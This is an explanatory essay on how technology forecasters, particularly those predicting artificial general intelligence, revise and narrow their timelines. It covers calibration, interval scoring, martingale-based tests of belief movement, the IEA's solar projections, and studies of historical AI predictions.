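# How technology forecasters revise and narrow their timelines, and whether narrowing signals accuracy

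## What a dated forecast contains and what it means to narrow it

Technology forecasters estimate when a capability that does not yet exist will arrive. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have published dates since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that a computer would pass for a human in conversation by 2000. Most now care about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, though their definitions differ and some have changed over time. They often revise their dates, and some also narrow a wide range to a smaller one or to a single year.

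In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of a 1990 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to be well established "sometime between 2020 and 2070" that computers can pass Turing's test. If a forecaster replaces a fifty-year range like this with a single year, they may have learned something that rules out most of the old range, or they may know no more than before and have only started to speak more definitely. A reader who sees only the two published forecasts cannot tell which.

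Kurzweil attached no probability to the fifty-year range, so nobody can say whether an arrival in 2075 would have surprised him a little or a great deal. The forecast date also depends on the milestone. In the same chapter, Kurzweil expected the first disputed reports of a computer passing the full test in the first decade of the 2000s, at least ten years before the start of his range for undisputed success. A forecaster who switched between these milestones could change the date without changing any belief about AI.

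### A forecast as a distribution over dates

A complete dated forecast is a probability distribution. It assigns a probability to each period in which the event might happen, and to the event never happening. Here is an invented forecast for AGI, published at the start of 2027.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 10% | 21% |
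| 2030 | 11% | 32% |
| 2031 | 8% | 40% |
| 2032 | 7% | 47% |
| 2033 | 6% | 53% |
| 2034–2040 | 20% | 73% |
| 2041–2050 | 17% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Here it is 2033, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%. The modal date, or mode, is the single most likely year, here 2030. An interval is a range of dates with a stated probability of containing the event. The central 80% interval excludes 10% of the probability at each end of the distribution, so here it runs from late 2028 to the end of 2050, or about 22 years. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns, about six and a half years for this median.

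This forecaster could honestly tell one journalist "2030", the mode of the forecast, and another "2033", the median. The mode is earlier because AGI cannot arrive before the present but could be decades away, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later without moving the mode. The mode has only an 11% probability, so a forecaster who names 2030 thinks there is an 89% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

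Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had forecast for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) restated this view as a mode of about 2025, an expected value (the probability-weighted average date) of 2028 and a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg said he had not become more pessimistic, but had only tried to quantify the same beliefs more systematically. A reader who saw "2025" replaced by an eighteen-year range might well have concluded that Legg had become less sure.

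Several newspapers made a related mistake in the winter of 2025–26 by comparing an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI in *AI 2027*, and they later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists the newspapers. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had moved from 2028 to December 2030. If 2028 means the middle of that year, the delay is about two and a half years. Measured from the middle of 2027, the old mode, it is about three and a half years, and the extra year comes entirely from mixing two statistics.

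### Moving is different from narrowing

Strictly, narrowing a forecast means reducing the width of its interval, whether or not the median changes. If every date in the invented forecast is moved three years later, the median becomes 2036 and the interval runs from late 2031 to the end of 2053, but the forecaster is exactly as uncertain as before. If the median instead stays at 2033 and the interval shrinks to 2030–2038, the forecaster is claiming to know much more, and anyone who tracks only the median will miss the change.

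Something close to this second case happened in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident". They were forecasting an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo had estimated the date in three ways, by extrapolating separately from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave similar answers, so, according to the fuller text of the update, he adopted the group's model with slightly more confidence than the model itself produced.

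How much three matching answers should count for depends on whether the methods could have disagreed. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors concede that they may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Brendan Halstead adjusted in the opposite direction, cutting the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%, because the original figures felt too confident. So two people working with the same model in the same month disagreed about whether its distribution was too wide or too narrow.

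### Three things that people call narrowing

A forecaster who shrinks an interval states more certainty than before. People also use "narrowing" for a change in a forecast's format or a change in a group of forecasters, neither of which requires anyone to become more certain.

The format changes when a forecaster, or a journalist on the forecaster's behalf, replaces a range with a single year. Legg did the reverse when he restated his forecast. A single year might be a mode, a median, or just a convenient title, and it usually comes with no probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in the full title of their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the "intelligence explosion" looked set to happen in 2027. In the text they forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would "likely" arrive that year, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. For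 AI that can automate all white-collar work, their probabilities of arrival before 2028 ran from 35% to 65%, which are striking numbers but still far from certainty.

The central dates of a group's members can move closer together while each member stays as uncertain as before. The percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published in August for the Automated Coder show how much the spread between central dates can differ from each person's uncertainty. These percentiles are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

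| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three medians are within 26 months of each other, so a survey that collected only medians would show something close to a consensus. But Eli Lifland's interval is about thirteen times as wide as Kokotajlo's.

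Agreement also depends on who is in the group. When Legg published the 2018–2036 interval, the researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that other people with comparable knowledge would not cluster around the same dates, so Legg needed to explain why they differed to justify 90% confidence in that window. Legg replied that the few people who followed both neuroscience and AGI design had roughly similar estimates, but granted that this was quite likely a selection bias. Shulman's objection seems right, because agreement among only those who share a particular view of the field is weak evidence of how wide the interval should be.

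### Why a narrow interval needs calibration

Other things equal, a narrow interval is more useful than a wide one. Someone planning a power station or a career can do more with 2031–2034 than with 2028–2050. But anybody can write down a narrow interval without knowing anything about the technology.

A narrow interval is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibrated 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) call the concentration of a forecast its "sharpness" and judge forecasters by the rule "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". A reader can measure sharpness on the day of publication because it depends only on the forecast, but checking calibration requires waiting for outcomes.

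Their simulation, loosely modelled on weather forecasting, shows why. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws a number representing the current state of the atmosphere from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number, again with variance 1. An expert sees the state of the atmosphere and forecasts accordingly. A second forecaster knows only the long-run climate, in which outcomes have mean 0 and variance 2, and issues the same forecast every time. Both produce 80% intervals that contain the outcome 80% of the time, but the expert's extra information makes the expert's intervals narrower, at about 2.6 units wide compared with about 3.6 for the climate forecaster.

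If the climate forecaster copies the expert's width without seeing the atmosphere, and keeps the interval centred on zero, the supposed 80% interval will contain the outcome only about 64% of the time. Psychologists use the term overprecision for stating intervals that are too narrow for one's accuracy. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from overestimating one's performance and from thinking oneself better than other people, and they cite experiments in which 90% intervals held the right answer less than half the time. Overprecision also differs from expecting a technology too soon. A forecaster who insists that AGI will arrive between 2070 and 2075 may be as overprecise as one who insists on 2027.

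Good coverage does not guarantee good forecasts, however. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who hands each task at random to one of three students. One student guesses too high, one guesses too low, and one gives too wide a spread. Over many rounds these errors offset one another almost perfectly, so a standard calibration check does not detect them. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both calibration and width.

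### Scoring an interval

The interval score does this with a single number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it works equally well for dates. For an interval from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the event falls outside the interval).

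Lower scores are better. If the event falls inside the interval, the second term is zero. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the score is the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the event falls outside it.

The factor of ten is chosen so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers moving the late end of an interval out by a year. The extra width adds one penalty point for certain, but it removes ten if the event comes later still. These balance when the chance of so late an event is 10%, which is where a central 80% interval should end. Under this score, forecasters who narrow their intervals to appear more certain should expect to do worse.

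The table scores three 80% intervals, first for an event in 2027 and then for an event in 2035.

| Interval | Score if the event comes in 2027 | Score if it comes in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2032 | 6 | 6 + (10 × 3) = 36 |
| 2030–2050 | 20 + (10 × 3) = 50 | 20 |
| 2033–2037 | 4 + (10 × 6) = 64 | 4 |

If the event happens in 2027, the narrowest interval scores worst and the twenty-year interval scores better, though both miss. The narrowest interval scores best if the event happens in 2035. A forecaster who publishes only a median date can't be tested this way, because only the distance between that date and the event can be scored.

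How a narrow forecast is judged can also depend on the choice of score. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, far higher than either suggested. One centres on 60 with a wide spread, the other on 80 with a narrower one. A score built from several intervals favours the narrower forecast because it came closer. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, favours the wider one. For arrival dates, a score that accounts for distance seems more sensible, because being wrong by two years usually matters less than being wrong by twenty.

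### Why one arrival date is a weak test

AGI, on any one definition, will arrive at most once, so the outcome gives only weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, while an overprecise forecaster's might contain it only 50% of the time. A hit is therefore 1.6 times as likely from the calibrated forecaster. A miss is only a little more informative, since even the calibrated forecaster misses one time in five. Over twenty separate events, the calibrated forecaster would average sixteen hits and the overprecise one ten, which would make them easier to tell apart.

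Asking more people about AGI does not supply those twenty events, because all their forecasts are tested against the same single outcome. If AI progress speeds up or stalls for a reason that none of fifty forecasters foresaw, all fifty will be wrong. Better evidence has to come from forecasters' records on many different questions, preferably ones that resolve within a few years, or from the pattern of their revisions. Revisions accumulate before the event happens, and a reader can check them for signs that a forecaster is responding to evidence consistently.

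## How far a consistent forecaster should move while becoming more certain

Suppose a forecaster's mean (probability-weighted average) date for AGI is 2040, but they are sure that next year's evidence will bring it forward to 2037. They should publish 2037 today, because they already believe AGI will arrive sooner than 2040. When forecasters make full use of what they know, the average change they expect in their own mean is always zero. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

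### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

A consistent forecaster's mean arrival date today must equal the probability-weighted average of the mean dates they might hold after seeing the next piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, for a mean of 2038, and an experiment next month will show which date is right. The mean then has a 60% chance of moving eight years earlier and a 40% chance of moving twelve years later. The expected change is zero, because 60% of eight and 40% of twelve are both 4.8.

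This forecaster can correctly say that the next change will probably be towards an earlier date. But the less likely change, towards a later date, is enough larger to make the average change zero. A long run of small changes in one direction can therefore be consistent, provided the forecaster always left some probability for a large change in the other direction.

The same rule applies to probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by 2035, because a probability is the mean of a quantity that equals one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. The rule does not apply to medians. The forecaster in the example has a median of 2030, which can only stay there or jump to 2050, so on average it will move later by eight years even though the forecaster has made no mistake. AI forecasters mostly publish medians, so tests designed for means fit their forecasts only roughly, and the fit is worst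 when the distribution is lopsided.

### How much movement a gain in certainty requires

The variance of a forecast is the average squared distance between the possible dates and the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the forecast's width in years. Call the arrival date *T*, today's mean *M*₀ and the mean after the next piece of evidence *M*₁. Then

*T* − *M*₀ = (*T* − *M*₁) + (*M*₁ − *M*₀).

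Now square both sides and average over everything the forecaster thinks might happen. The left side becomes today's variance. On the right, the square of (*T* − *M*₁) becomes the variance that the forecaster expects to remain after the evidence, and the square of (*M*₁ − *M*₀) becomes the expected squared movement of the mean. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(*T* − *M*₁)(*M*₁ − *M*₀), but its average is zero. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, *M*₁ is the mean given that evidence, so the remaining errors *T* − *M*₁ cancel out. This leaves

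expected squared movement = today's variance − expected remaining variance.

In the two-date forecast, the variance is 60% of 8² plus 40% of 12², or 96, and the experiment will reduce it to zero. The expected squared movement is the same sum, 96.

Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation falls from 10 years to 4, as they expected. If their forecast follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, their 80% interval shrinks from about 26 years to about 10. The variance falls by 84, from 100 to 16, so the mean should typically have moved by the square root of 84, or about 9 years. If the possible moves are also normally distributed, the mean has only about a 9% chance of moving by less than a year, and a 17% chance of moving by less than two.

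Spreading the change over many revisions doesn't avoid this. If the forecaster becomes more certain at a steady rate over twelve monthly updates, each update should typically move the mean by about 2.6 years. Some of these moves will cancel, but the first and last means will still typically be about 9 years apart.

A forecaster who narrows this much around almost the same date may have started with the right date and then seen evidence that happened to confirm it. That should occur about one time in eleven, so a single case is unusual but only weak evidence against the forecaster. If the same person did it for three unrelated technologies, the chance would be below one in a thousand, and it would be much more likely that they had narrowed their intervals without learning enough to justify it.

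### The same rule for probabilities

A forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive has no finite mean date, so this calculation doesn't work for them. We can instead ask for the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives the rule for such yes-or-no questions. It measures the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

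They illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin. An observer initially assigns a 25% probability to two heads and updates after each toss.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of two heads over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, then tails | 1/4 | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, then either | 1/2 | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

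The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4. Any other question that starts at 25% and resolves must also have an average movement of 3/16, even if the evidence arrives in hundreds of small pieces over ten years.

Augenblick and Rabin's test depends on squaring the changes. If their plain sizes were added instead, there would be no limit to test against, because a consistent forecaster's probability can move back and forth in tiny steps for any total distance. A squared change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, while ten changes of one point add only 0.001. Frequent small updates therefore contribute little, and forecasters who make them have tended to be more accurate in forecasting tournaments.

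Consistent forecasters sometimes become less certain. Someone at 75% who meets contrary evidence and returns to 50% has gained uncertainty, but uncertainty only has to fall on average over many such changes. For a single change from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). This is positive when the forecaster moves towards 50% and negative when they move away from it. A forecaster therefore has too much movement if their probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%.

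### Biases that cause too much or too little movement

Augenblick and Rabin connect this drift to four known errors of judgement. In their example, a forecaster starts at 20% and then receives either a favourable or an unfavourable report. The favourable report is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and the unfavourable report is four times as likely if it won't happen as if it will. Each biased forecaster either counts some of the evidence twice or gives it half its proper weight. The last column averages the two outcomes, using the 32% chance of a favourable report implied by the 20% starting forecast.

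| Forecaster | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Counts the new report twice (overreaction) | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Half-forgets earlier evidence (base-rate neglect) | 67% | 11% | 29% |
| Half-ignores the new report (underreaction) | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Counts earlier evidence twice (confirmation bias) | 20% | 2% | 7% |

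Only the consistent forecaster's average stays at 20%. Overreaction and base-rate neglect pull the average towards 50% and cause too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias push it away from 50% and cause too little. For a long series of reports, the results for base-rate neglect and confirmation bias have been proved only when the bias is strong.

Overreaction and strong confirmation bias both leave a forecaster too certain. People who overreact get there through large, visible changes of mind, while people with strong confirmation bias hardly move. If the latter have settled on the wrong answer, most of their movement comes in one huge correction when the truth emerges. A forecaster whose dates have moved a lot may therefore still have narrowed too far.

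Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 probability estimates made by 3,408 people about 291 events in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2014. The organisers recruited volunteers through scientific societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Augenblick and Rabin added the actual outcome to the end of each sequence of estimates and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction.

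Careless reporting probably does not explain the excess movement. To produce all of it, people who believed a probability was 50% would have had to report figures that scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of the year also had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, which looks more like a habit than the result of chance swings in the news.

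The same calculation gives results much closer to equality for sports betting and a baseball algorithm than the volunteers' 20%. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much during nearly 300,000 sporting events, or about 1% too much without the smallest bets. A baseball website's algorithm for estimating each team's chance of winning moved 7% too little. The volunteers' figure comes from questions that resolved within a few years, though. People forecasting AGI wait much longer to find out whether they were right, and they may have different habits.

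Excess movement is also a different fault from poor calibration. A forecaster who remembers only the latest report, and always states the correct probability given that report alone, is perfectly calibrated but swings back and forth without ever learning anything. A forecaster who never notices an important piece of evidence can still pass the movement test, because their beliefs are consistent with what they did see.

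### Limits of judging a single forecaster

It is very hard to show from a single sequence of forecasts that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless they commit a gaffe. Suppose the daily risk is small and the overall chance of winning starts at 50%. On each day without a gaffe, a consistent forecaster raises the probability by less than one percentage point. If the politician gets through a hundred days and wins, the total movement is about 0.003, far below the expected 0.25. This happens half the time. In the other half, a gaffe drops the probability to zero in one step, and these large drops bring the average up to 0.25.

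The probability of AGI by a fixed date could behave similarly, falling a little in each uneventful month and jumping after an unexpected breakthrough. One forecaster's smooth record on AGI is therefore poor evidence of stubbornness. The proof shows that for any threshold, however low, some kind of evidence would keep a consistent forecaster's total movement below it at least half the time.

Movement on a single question can count against a forecaster only when it is extreme. A consistent forecaster who starts at 50% can have total movement above 5 at most 5% of the time, because a higher rate would raise the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit of about 2.07 and think, from numerical work, that the true figure is near 1.31. A forecaster who changed their probability of AGI by ten percentage points every month would need almost eleven years to reach 1.31.

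Adding up movement over more questions makes it more informative. For 200 separate questions that all start at 50%, total movement should average 50 and fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. With twenty questions, the same method still gives no lower limit. These limits allow for the worst possible pattern of evidence. The test that Augenblick and Rabin used on the tournament averages over many individual changes and is more sensitive, but it also needs a lot of data.

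A list of mean dates without variances is even weaker evidence of inconsistency, because any sequence of means, however erratic, could be very likely for some consistent forecaster. Suppose a forecaster's mean has a 99.9% chance of moving one year earlier at each update and a 0.1% chance of moving 999 years later. The expected change is zero, so the forecaster is consistent, yet has a 99% chance of moving the date earlier ten times in a row. This would be an absurd forecast of AGI, but ruling it out requires knowing how much probability the forecaster puts on very late dates.

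Even rough limits on the possible dates restrict how far a consistent forecaster should be expected to move. If the forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2047, and their mean is 2032, the expected sum of squared changes in that mean is at most 5 × 15, or 75. That corresponds to a typical overall move of less than nine years. Readers can make this check only if the forecaster publishes a range as well as a date.

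### Nordhaus's test of successive revisions

Economists have long had to work with point forecasts alone, so they look for patterns in the direction of revisions. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, studied successive forecasts of the same event, such as next year's oil price. If each forecast uses all the information available at the time, revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. Suppose new evidence justifies moving a date ten years earlier, but the forecaster moves it by five years now, three next year and two the year after. The first revision then predicts the other two.

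Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty showed a positive correlation between successive revisions, meaning that an upward revision tended to be followed by another. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, a related study by Nordhaus and Durlauf, examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 to the consensus forecast and the forecasts of four major forecasters. It points to the same explanation, that forecasters took in news slowly and disliked making large, rapid changes.

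This seems to contradict the excess movement in the geopolitical tournament, but the forecasters had different incentives. Nordhaus and Durlauf studied professionals whose clients could see every change, and who may therefore prefer to correct themselves gradually. The tournament's volunteers had much less to lose by changing their minds.

Professionals do not always revise too slowly. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008), in *Here Is the News*, analysed a Bank of England survey in which City firms, universities and consultancies submitted up to nine successive forecasts of the same inflation figure. Individual forecasters' successive revisions were negatively correlated, so an upward revision tended to be followed by a downward one. They attribute this to errors specific to each forecaster that come and go from quarter to quarter. In the average forecast, where such errors largely cancel, the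 correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

Nordhaus's test can be run without knowing the outcome, but it requires a fair number of revisions, and a forecaster usually makes only a few before any one event. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows how to get enough revisions by pooling them across several events, but forecasts of AGI's arrival concern only one event.

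The test can also miss slow updating. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who gave each new piece of evidence 85% of its proper weight. With 100 sequences, a simple correlation test detected the error 14% of the time, compared with 63% for the movement test. A positive result from a short sequence may also mislead, because a rare large move in the opposite direction may not have happened yet. This is one reason to be cautious about any short run of revisions to earlier dates, such as Eli Lifland's.

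### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has revised its solar power projections in one direction over a much longer run of forecasts. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra has charted the solar projections in the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* since 2002 against what happened. They rise steadily with each edition, according to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). As late as 2018, the agency's central scenario showed annual demand for solar panels declining until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

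Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the pattern arose. Each year the agency raised the starting point of its projection to match the latest installations, but still projected roughly flat annual installations from there. If these projections were forecasts, they would fail Nordhaus's test, because a reader who had seen several editions could predict that the next would be higher.

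In its answers to common questions about the *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), the IEA wrote that the publication "is not, and has never been, a forecast". Its main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have already adopted or announced. The agency argued that solar outgrew the projections because governments introduced stronger policies, above all in China after 2007. It called the charge that it had underestimated solar a "misunderstanding or mischaracterization".

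The IEA had also explained, in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, why it expected growth to slow. The world added a record 97 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2017. If annual additions kept growing by 27% a year, they would exceed 2,100 gigawatts in 2030, over six times the capacity of all the power technologies built in 2015. The combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 gigawatts a year. The IEA warned that without stronger policies, the solar market "may stagnate or decline".

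The reply is partly fair. The martingale property applies to expectations, and a projection that assumes fixed policies need not satisfy it. But according to the same article, China raised its solar target for 2020 from 1.8 gigawatts in 2008 to 105 gigawatts by the end of 2016. After several such increases, anyone trying to predict solar growth should have expected more. A reader who treated the scenario as a forecast would have done better to add the usual upward revision in advance.

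In April 2025, pv magazine reported on a review of every outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022. The review found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of renewables, especially solar, were largely too low. Even Greenpeace's projections fell below actual solar growth, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*.

The agency has also had to raise the shorter-term figures that it labels as forecasts. Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reported that in May 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% from figures published six months earlier. The agency can't excuse that revision by saying the figures were scenarios rather than forecasts, but one large increase after a record year isn't evidence of a predictable pattern. The criticism has continued, and Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes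 a new book about the agency's consistent underestimates.

Many AI forecasts are also conditional. The August 2026 dates from Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody holds development back. If governments or companies repeatedly slow it down, a forecaster could keep moving those dates later without being inconsistent, and a reader who treated them as unconditional would have been too early every time.

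## What the passing of time alone does to a forecast

Forecasters have to revise even in a year with no news. Suppose someone thinks AGI could arrive in any of the next thirty years, and the first of those years ends without it. They must take away the probability they gave to that year and share it among the later dates, in proportion to what each date already had. If *F*(*t*) is the original probability of arrival by date *t*, the new probability is

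[*F*(*t*) − *F*(now)] ÷ [1 − *F*(now)].

The invented forecast published at the start of 2027 has its median in mid-2033 and gives a 32% chance that AGI arrives within the first four years. If AGI has still not arrived at the start of 2031, the forecaster removes that 32% and divides the probability of every later period by the remaining 0.68. The new median is mid-2038. It has moved five years later in four years because the years that passed included the most likely ones. The late end of the 80% interval, which was the end of 2050, moves to a later date that the forecaster never specified.

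### Three shapes of distribution

As time passes without a technology arriving, the forecast interval for its arrival can narrow, widen or stay the same width, depending on how quickly the probability of a very long wait falls. Gurvich and Naumova (2022), in *Supercentenarian paradox*, classify human lifetimes in the same way, by whether the chance of surviving falls faster than an exponential curve, at the same rate, or more slowly.

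In the simplest case, the exponential, a technology has the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is about 5%, the mean wait is 20 years. The probability of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−*t*/20), which falls to one half after 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 years. The 80% interval runs from 2.1 to 46.1 years ahead, a width of about 44 years. If the technology still hasn't arrived ten years later, the same formula applies to the remaining wait, so the median is again 13.9 years ahead and the interval is again about 44 years wide. A forecaster who gave a median of "late 2040" at the start of 2027 should give "late 2050" at the start of 2037.

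If a forecaster gives a technology a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the mean arrival date moves one year later for every year it doesn't arrive. These revisions are consistent, even though they can look like repeated excuses. Each year, the mean date has a 95% chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving 19 years earlier because the technology has arrived, so the expected change is zero.

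A normal distribution has much thinner tails. A forecast made in 2010 might be centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years. Its 80% interval would run from 2027 to 2053, about 26 years. If 2040 arrives without the event, only the later half of the distribution remains, so the interval runs from 2041 to 2056, about 15 years, and the median moves to 2046. If 2050 also arrives without the event, the interval shrinks to about 11 years and the median is only four years away. The longer the technology is overdue, the more certain this forecaster becomes that it is about to arrive. That might be sensible for a power station that is nearly finished, but it seems perverse for an unsolved research problem. It follows entirely from having given almost no probability to very late dates.

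In the third case, known as Lindy's law, the expected wait grows with the time people have already waited. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that if the expected remaining time is always proportional to the age so far, the distribution must be a power law, which has a very heavy tail. Suppose the expected further wait always equals the wait so far. A wait that has already lasted *L* years then has a probability of (*L*/*x*)² of lasting more than *x* years in total. The 80% interval for when the wait will end is 42 years wide after 20 years of waiting and 105 years wide after 50.

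The table compares the three forecasts in 2010 and 2040, assuming the technology has not arrived and that the wait in the heavy-tailed case began in 1990.

| Distribution | Median wait in 2010 | Median wait in 2040 | Width of 80% interval in 2010 | Width of 80% interval in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 44 years | 44 years |
| Normal | 30 years | 6.7 years | 26 years | 15 years |
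| Heavy-tailed | 8.3 years | 20.7 years | 42 years | 105 years |

A forecaster who is unsure how hard a problem is can end up with something like the heavy-tailed case. Suppose they think it equally likely that a technology is easy, with a mean wait of 5 years, or hard, with a mean wait of 50. The median wait is 9 years. If ten years pass without success, that alone raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 86%. The median remaining wait is then 27 years, and the 80% interval has widened from about 80 years to about 105.

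Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest a distinction that helps in choosing between these shapes. Some progress comes by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and some needs new insights. People not directly involved in a project are often fairly good at estimating how long grind will take. Insights are much harder to date, so forecasts that depend on them need far wider ranges. Armstrong and Sotala complain that many predictions of AI from growing computer power treat the problem as grind without showing that no new insight is needed.

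### How much narrowing is arithmetic

The forecaster in the normal case cut an interval from 26 years to 15 after learning only that the event had not happened by 2040. Anyone could have calculated the narrower interval from that fact and the original forecast, so the narrowing is not evidence of insight. A reader can check whether a forecaster has added anything by conditioning the old forecast on the event not having happened yet and comparing the result with the new forecast.

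The update is easy to calculate when the median date passes without the technology arriving, because that rules out half the original probability. The old 75% date becomes the new median, and the old 90% date becomes an 80% date. In August 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. If it has not arrived by the end of November 2027 and he has learned nothing else, his probability for April 2030 should fall to about 80%. He would need a reason other than the passing of time to keep it at 90%.

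The same comparison can show whether a receding date is reasonable. A forecaster with a constant 5% yearly chance can reasonably postpone the median every year for decades, but only because their original forecast gave long waits enough probability. Suppose another forecaster gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving within a year and spreads the other 10% evenly over the following twenty years. If the year passes without it, the new median should be ten years away. If they say "90% within a year" again, they have replaced their old forecast with a new one.

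### Twenty years to human-level AI

An old complaint about AI researchers is that they always say human-level AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed were spread over a similar range of distances. They also tested a rival idea, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

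The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were apparently those marked "expert authority". That label described how someone had reached a date, so an AI researcher who gave a model or an argument counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the criticism and blamed a miscommunication about how he had coded the data.

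Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the predictors' field, using a wider window of 10 to 25 years. That window contained 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else, or 36% overall. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Some clustering remains after the correction, though it is weak among ordinary AI researchers, and the results contradict the claim that experts look just like everyone else.

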